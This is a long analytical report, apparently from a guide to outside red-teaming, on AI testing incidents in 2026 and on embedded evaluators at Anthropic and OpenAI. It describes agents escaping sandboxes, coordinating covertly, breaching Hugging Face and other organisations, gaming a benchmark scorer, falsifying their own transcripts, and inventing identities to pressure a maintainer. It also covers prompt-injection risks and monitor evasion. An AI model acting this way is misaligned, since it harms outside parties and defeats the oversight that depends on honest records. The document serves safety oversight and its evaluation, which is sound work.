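In each case, the risk of a new feature depends on the rest of the product, as Slack's file feature shows. Reading PDFs would be fairly safe in an assistant with no private data and no power to act. The hotel assistant's system already holds guests' bookings, so if PDF reading were added, the testers should try to use an uploaded file to get another guest's details.

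A deployer can often restrict a tool so that it no longer gives attackers a path to data, which usually costs less than a test. The hotel chain could limit its email tool to sending a fixed confirmation that ordinary software fills in from the recipient's own booking. An attacker then couldn't use a hidden instruction to steal other guests' details through the tool. Restricting the tool to addresses found in bookings would not be enough, because an attacker could book a room and receive another guest's details at the address on that booking. With the fixed confirmation, the chain would need only a regression test and a check that the restriction works.

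## Incidents in 2026: the Hugging Face attack and breaches during safety tests

An organisation can book outside testers before it connects a new tool, but it can't predict when an incident will happen, and responders rarely know at first what went wrong. Safety tests caused several serious incidents in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skill, and agents that AISI was testing tried to deceive real people on the open internet. A company that responds to such an incident by ordering another test needs to know whether that test is safe to run.

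### The attack and its discovery

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that developers share. OpenAI had given the agents that attacked it tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking misuse to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

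The isolation had failed well before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents began leaving messages for each other in May in an internal service that supplied them with software, and some agents reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both problems late that month. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that it could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software service, and OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

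By the next day agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them should have prompted an earlier response.

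Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The company says it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

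On 19 July a separate alert prompted OpenAI to look at its agents again. The next day, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It then learned that its own agents were involved, and told Hugging Face. It admitted its role publicly on 21 July.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers and check key technical findings. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

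Two METR researchers and a Redwood researcher contracted by METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records. The investigators could read the agents' raw reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request each dataset. They also could not run the main model from the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either.

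The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive the security damage was, how the company responded, what repairs it planned, and how training had produced the behaviour.

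METR had recently asked for much more access than OpenAI allowed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also thought a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner, and OpenAI allowed roughly that kind of inquiry.

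The records that OpenAI supplied improved with each visit.

| Visit | Records | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message record came late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with time to study the messages | The main kinds of message and how coordination developed, but also that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
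| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, holding a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board | How many agents took part, in what order events happened, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

The original plan covered only the first visit. If METR had stopped there, it would have published a report with few firm conclusions and missed the falsified records. METR discovered how much was missing by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity, and then assembled the larger set of transcripts.

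Any outside investigator working from material the company has selected could use the same check. OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which was a sensible way to find attackers quickly but gave a poor picture of the whole group.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms, and stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

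A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The objection is fair when it comes to control of the text. Still, the voluntary arrangement gave investigators access nine days after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, while the company's own inquiry was still under way. OpenAI also invited them back twice when they said their evidence was incomplete.

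Relying on one of the models that had taken part in the attack also limited METR's independence. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a routine change. METR noticed no lies from Sol but was not confident that it would have detected any. Having another company's model check the central claims would have helped, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to read its records.

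### What the outsiders found

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The agents divided up work, passed projects to successors with more of their computing budget left, and persuaded some agents to ruin their own chances of finishing a task so that others could learn from the result. METR thinks even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of this alone.

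The right fix depends heavily on why the agents attacked. In its technical report, OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, but METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Although many could already produce the correct flag without solving the task, they inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would fail them unless they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they could have submitted the flag days earlier and passed.

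OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to METR's view. It still names the search for solutions as a primary cause but acknowledges that some agents kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had the right flag. A company can address attacks meant to steal answers by protecting the answers better, but if agents attack because they see no honest way to pass, it also has to remove impossible tasks and train agents to stop when they meet one. OpenAI says it is working on such training.

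The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI counted 198 of 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. Both figures could be right, because a model might have passed some impossible tasks by a route that OpenAI's scorer did not check. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

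METR and OpenAI differ more sharply over the agents' tampering with their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had falsified what a command did or returned. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two may mean different logs, but METR says the changes appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

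All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments. It found no agent that had edited its own reasoning, but it could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI should settle this disagreement because its new safeguards depend heavily on monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions.

METR also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. OpenAI and METR both report that some agents recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join, but they were a small minority. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

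### Cause, repair and related failures

After an incident, a company has to establish the cause, check that the repair works, and look for related failures. Establishing the cause means reading records and interviewing people, which doesn't require red teaming. The other two tasks do, because an attacker may not repeat the original method. By 26 August, outsiders had done much more to investigate the cause than to check the repair.

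| Task | Who had worked on it by 26 August | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the cause | OpenAI, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood | Transcripts, system logs and interviews |
| Check that the repair works | OpenAI; JFrog, which makes the software that the agents had misused, for its own patches | Attacks on the research environment; old transcripts run through new monitors |
| Search for related failures | OpenAI | A review of millions of past runs and a new evaluation of agents' tendency to attack infrastructure |

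Even the investigation of the cause was only partly independent. METR could explain what the agents were trying to do in July, but only OpenAI examined how they had learned to do it. OpenAI found that, during one of the research model's training runs, agents probed systems outside the task more often and serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents became more common. In some cases training had rewarded this behaviour. These findings are plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has confirmed them in either report.

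The repair needed the most scrutiny because OpenAI had already repaired this environment once. The fixes of 5 and 6 July closed the known route to administrator control and wiped the message board. OpenAI does not describe anyone attacking the rebuilt service before the evaluations restarted, and agents found another way out within a day. The company says that it had tested and validated the sandbox (the isolated environment), but that the agents combined previously unknown flaws.

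An outside red team brought in on 6 July might not have found those flaws, because a few people with a few days cannot search as widely as tens of thousands of agents. But it might well have asked whether agents could still leave messages for each other. According to OpenAI, the managers responsible for the response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

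The second repair was far more extensive. OpenAI locked away the research model, put stronger barriers around risky work, and paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. It does not name an outside tester for that red teaming. Using replays, OpenAI also found that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

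This is a useful regression test, but it uses an attack that OpenAI had already studied closely. An early alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff received one but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outside red team could test that rule by triggering a realistic alert at three in the morning, without warning the people on call, and timing how long the run continues.

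OpenAI reviewed past runs for related failures and found an agent that had broken into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the program and received a high score for it. But a review of records can find only what agents have already had an opportunity to do. AISI's simulation for Astra went further by giving a new model the opportunity to misbehave. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

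### Breaches at AISI and Anthropic

AISI had good reason to build that simulation, because on the morning of 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they soon found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models.

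AISI had been comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented identities to pressure one of them into accepting its code and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of this one effort, so although they show what a model can do unprompted, they are poor evidence of how often it would happen.

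AISI's agents reached the internet without escaping the sandbox, because AISI had deliberately allowed access so that they could download tools. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. This mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

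One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents followed them. Similarly, at OpenAI on 19 July, a different research model found credentials and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. In both cases, agents could continue what agents in an earlier run had started. This also undermines the measurements, because the score of an agent that had help is weak evidence of what it can do alone.

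The timing of AISI's incident is hard to excuse. Its agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that agents in a hacking evaluation had attacked a real company. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Allowing internet access made AISI's exercise more exposed than OpenAI's, if anything, though OpenAI's incident may have seemed less relevant because its agents had broken out of an isolated environment.

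According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that the incidents involving AISI and another testing organisation, Irregular, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the developers' new tools. That theory fits AISI poorly, because AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

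On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with some breaches occurring as early as April. On 31 August, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

A halt like this reduces the risk that outsiders' hacking tests will harm strangers, but it also limits the evidence a developer has about what its next model can do before customers receive it. If testing is still halted when the model is otherwise ready to launch, the developer has to delay the launch or release the model with less outside evidence. It should therefore decide early which checks would allow testing to resume.

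### When to test at once and when to wait

After an incident, the company should first stop the harm and preserve the records. An outside test becomes urgent once the company has a fix and wants to switch the system back on. The test is most valuable when the incident harmed people outside the company, the cause remains uncertain, staff had overlooked earlier warnings, or a previous fix failed. All four were true of OpenAI by 20 July. For a minor fault with an obvious cause, the company's own regression test is usually enough.

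If the hotel chain's assistant emails one guest's passport number to another guest, the chain should disable the email tool, keep the conversation logs and work out what happened. If the cause was an instruction hidden in a review, the chain's developers might block that wording. Outside testers should then try other wordings and other sources of text before the chain turns the tool back on, and check whether the same weakness lets a stranger obtain a refund. They can start before the full history of the incident is known, as long as the chain can tell them what it changed and why.

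An incident at another organisation can also justify a test if both organisations share a model, a tool or a way of working. If another company's booking assistant leaked data through the email service that the hotel chain also uses, the chain should at least try that attack on its own product. It would not need to respond to every breach in the news.

Testing has to wait when the test environment caused the incident, or when the company can't yet rule that out. The failures at OpenAI and AISI suggest what to check first:

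- Whether agents can reach the internet or each other, and whether the test really requires it. AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access each time.
- Whether earlier runs have left behind accounts, credentials or messages.
- Whether a model can complete every task by the intended route, and whether its instructions state what is out of bounds. OpenAI's figures for Astra in AISI's simulation show how much a clear instruction can help.
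- Whether somebody is watching the test as it runs and has the authority to stop it. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the first unsanctioned action.

The organisation that runs the environment should not be the only one to check it. AISI has planned an independent review by METR, though the two were still settling its scope when AISI published its report. A developer with highly capable models could have outsiders attack the environment before any agent runs in it. This is also red teaming, and it can go ahead during a halt because it does not involve running the dangerous model.

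Some tests of the model itself can also continue. Testers can question it without giving it tools, or let it act on a simulated internet, as AISI did with Astra. The results may be less realistic, especially if the model detects the simulation, but a mistake will not affect outside computers.

The hotel chain can do something similar at little cost. Its testers can attack a copy of the assistant with invented guest records, an email tool that records messages without sending them, and a refund tool that moves no money. The chain would then rarely have to postpone a test after an incident.

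## Permanent outside access: METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

A commissioned test lasts a few days or weeks, but the provider keeps training and using its models afterwards. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, who stay inside the company. Anthropic gave METR access close to an employee's. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations, two months after its chief executive promised to match Anthropic.

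### What a test before release can miss

Outside evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) describes what such testing can miss. A model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless until the company deployed it.

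The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for the points about internal use and procedures. No test before release would have covered the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release that model. Testing the model alone also wouldn't have revealed that staff would let a suspicious run continue after an alert. The attack is weaker evidence about models that recognise tests, because the agents knew they were in an evaluation and misbehaved anyway.

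Apollo had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But OpenAI's own account of the attack supports the facts the argument relies on.

AISI has described a middle option, in which outsiders test a model at intervals throughout its life. They would return when a model in training beats the previous best, when the company adds tools or makes other large changes, and when outside research makes existing models more capable. They would find dangerous abilities earlier but learn less about the company's procedures, because visiting testers seldom see how staff normally handle an alarm.

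*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that embedded evaluators start with how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to escalate concerns. It argues that companies can share more when evaluators work under the company's security controls.

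Working inside the company can also help when a developer refuses to publish how it trained a model. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could inspect the details and publish only a conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn, but argues that specialists in deceptive models can build expertise by working with several developers. They can do that only if more than one company gives them access.

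### METR at Anthropic

In a September 2026 essay calling for slower development of advanced models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and his critics later held him to that phrase.

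On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive such access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The lack of architecture details could matter because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning a monitor can read.

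METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms are much better for METR than the ones it accepted for the Hugging Face investigation in August, which let OpenAI remove anything non-public.

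Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought a large say over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. In a proposal published the day before the announcement, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

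Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

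The lowest tier does not meet Anthropic's own standard. According to Infobae, the company says evaluators need freedom to publish, as well as expertise, independence and sufficient access. Refusing to approve a report would probably also conflict with SecureBio's conditions. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

On money, Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

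On 5 November, METR released an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, which a test of a finished model could hardly have shown. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before October, so it may not have needed the new access for all of this work.

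### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It offered them internal resources such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Each organisation receives what OpenAI thinks its evaluation needs, and the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

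Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, by testing four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

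Red teaming can provide evidence mainly on the second claim. For the others, Apollo needs records that an ordinary outside tester would never see. OpenAI has agreed to supply code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including reasoning and rewards where available, and to let Apollo query checkpoints directly. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has promised not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

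Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from them. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

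Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to check how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a few models, their unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce may ask for more access as it works. It has promised to publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined, which could help later evaluators negotiate with the company.

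Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information from the report, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction is serious because if Transluce found that such a model was deceptive, the public would not learn of it from the report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above OpenAI's management would at least be warned.

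METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again, after a similar exercise earlier in 2026. That work is close to ordinary red teaming, except that it targets the monitors rather than the model.

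Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little reason to treat Goodfire as an independent judge of them.

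The differences from Anthropic's agreement with METR are clearest for Apollo and Transluce, which described their terms in detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | Agreed questions about alignment and its evaluation |
| Length | Continuing access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
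| Access to staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Apollo may talk only to authorised employees |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, architecture | Whatever lies outside the agreed access; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance | No veto on conclusions about agreed models; broader redactions; Transluce may not publish on internal-only models |
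| Money | Evaluators should hold no equity and not depend on the company | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but objected to the terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because they show investigators their blind spots. She added that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that a real employee would find such conditions very strange.

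Slack access would probably have helped before the Hugging Face attack, because an assessor who could read staff discussions might have connected the separate warning signs. An assessor limited to approved contacts and selected records would have had to know what to ask for.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use.

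This is a fair defence of starting with a pilot. Two months is a short time to decide what outsiders may see at a company whose secrets are very valuable to competitors and hostile governments. OpenAI also chose four organisations with different skills, whereas Anthropic has so far given its highest level of access to only one.

But it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce had reason to describe its new partner generously, yet it says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which the leading AI companies had signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, and its terms should show whether OpenAI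 is moving towards what Altman promised.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Some of the distrust came from events in October. Early that month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any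 of the company's intellectual property. The researchers' open letter, described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang warned that remaining employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would generally forgive mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI declined to describe the breach, saying it usually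 keeps employment matters private.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details private, but outsiders can't check its account without them. The researchers know what OpenAI told them when it dismissed them, but they may not know everything its investigation found. Korbak and Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so it did not pull back in any obvious way.

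The dispute could still weaken embedded evaluation at OpenAI, because assessors learn little from employees who are unsure what they may say. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that his former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI's list of approved contacts might reassure the employees on it, because they have written permission to talk, but it doesn't help an engineer who has noticed a problem and isn't on the list. Anthropic's rule is easier for staff to apply, since they can share anything with METR except information in three named categories.

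### Money and the supply of testers

Anthropic's rule on financial independence is hardest to apply to Accenture, the consulting company it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work directly. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The fee may matter little to a company as large as Accenture, but Accenture presumably doesn't want to embarrass a business partner.

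Anthropic has acknowledged the problem and said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. With pooled funding, several developers would pay into a common fund, so no evaluator would rely on the company it was examining. The evaluator might still hesitate to offend the industry as a whole, a problem that government funding would mostly avoid.

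On 18 September, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders signed an open letter that would rule out Accenture's arrangement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The forum is an industry group whose chair works for Transluce, so its members could gain from a rule that keeps large consultancies out. The rule is still sensible, because an assessed company can punish a consultancy for a harsh report through contracts unrelated to safety.

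Nonprofits have a different difficulty, which is paying for the work. Anthropic has discussed pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves, and Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI. This protects their independence, but they then need donors to pay for expensive staff to spend months inside far richer companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that this kind of evaluation needs a viable business model.

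There are also too few evaluators. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and rising computing costs were already straining them. METR alone has since taken on the access at Anthropic, two assessments at OpenAI and an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents, and AISI has planned for METR to review the July breaches there.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that the team at Anthropic is big enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Krell answers that banks get whole teams of examiners, with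 rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

The bank comparison is also weak because a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas METR works at Anthropic only with Anthropic's permission. The wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators had already influenced METR's Hugging Face report, and that pressure could grow when its staff see the same Anthropic employees every day and need their help. Rotating staff would help, but a small organisation has few people to rotate, and each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

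Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms let evaluators delay a training run or a launch.

### What continuous access can replace

Embedded evaluators could make launch triggers less important at Anthropic, and perhaps later at OpenAI. A team that had followed Astra through training would have known far more about its behaviour than Apollo could learn in three days. The team could also have investigated odd behaviour when it appeared, without waiting for an invitation. Records from ordinary internal work would have been especially useful, because a model has less reason to suspect a test there.

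Embedded evaluators can also notice events that should trigger a specialist test. If METR saw that a new model had become much better at biology during training, it could recommend that Anthropic bring in virologists months before the planned release. This would partly solve the problem of nobody inside the company recognising such events.

OpenAI's pilots are too short to do all of this. Transluce and Apollo have six weeks or four months of access, so their work is closer to a scheduled test, though with unusually good records. OpenAI will need new agreements for later training runs, and it should keep its older triggers until it signs them.

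Even permanent access would not replace attacks on the finished product. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly studying whether its models and monitors behave as intended. Before a high-risk launch, a provider still needs attackers as skilled as those who tested ChatGPT agent, working on the configuration that customers will use. NPR quotes Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, as saying that evaluations become less reliable as their scope widens from a model to a whole system and then to many agents. A broad internal assessment is thus a poor reason to skip a narrow test of one dangerous feature.

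A deployer gains nothing directly from any of these agreements. METR's staff at Anthropic will not examine the hotel chain's refund tool, its instructions or the reviews its assistant reads. If METR reports that a model tends to hide its mistakes, the chain can treat the report as a reason to test its own product, but it still has to arrange that test. It may also have to wait longer for testers if providers hire more of them for permanent posts. The chain can reduce that risk by looking for a security firm with experience of prompt injection, since it doesn't need specialists in training runs.

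## European Union rules: the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how much to show their embedded evaluators. European Union law gives the makers of the most advanced models less choice over testing. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires these companies to test their models by attacking them, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out when they should also bring in outside testers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects such companies to test their models.

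### Who the Code covers

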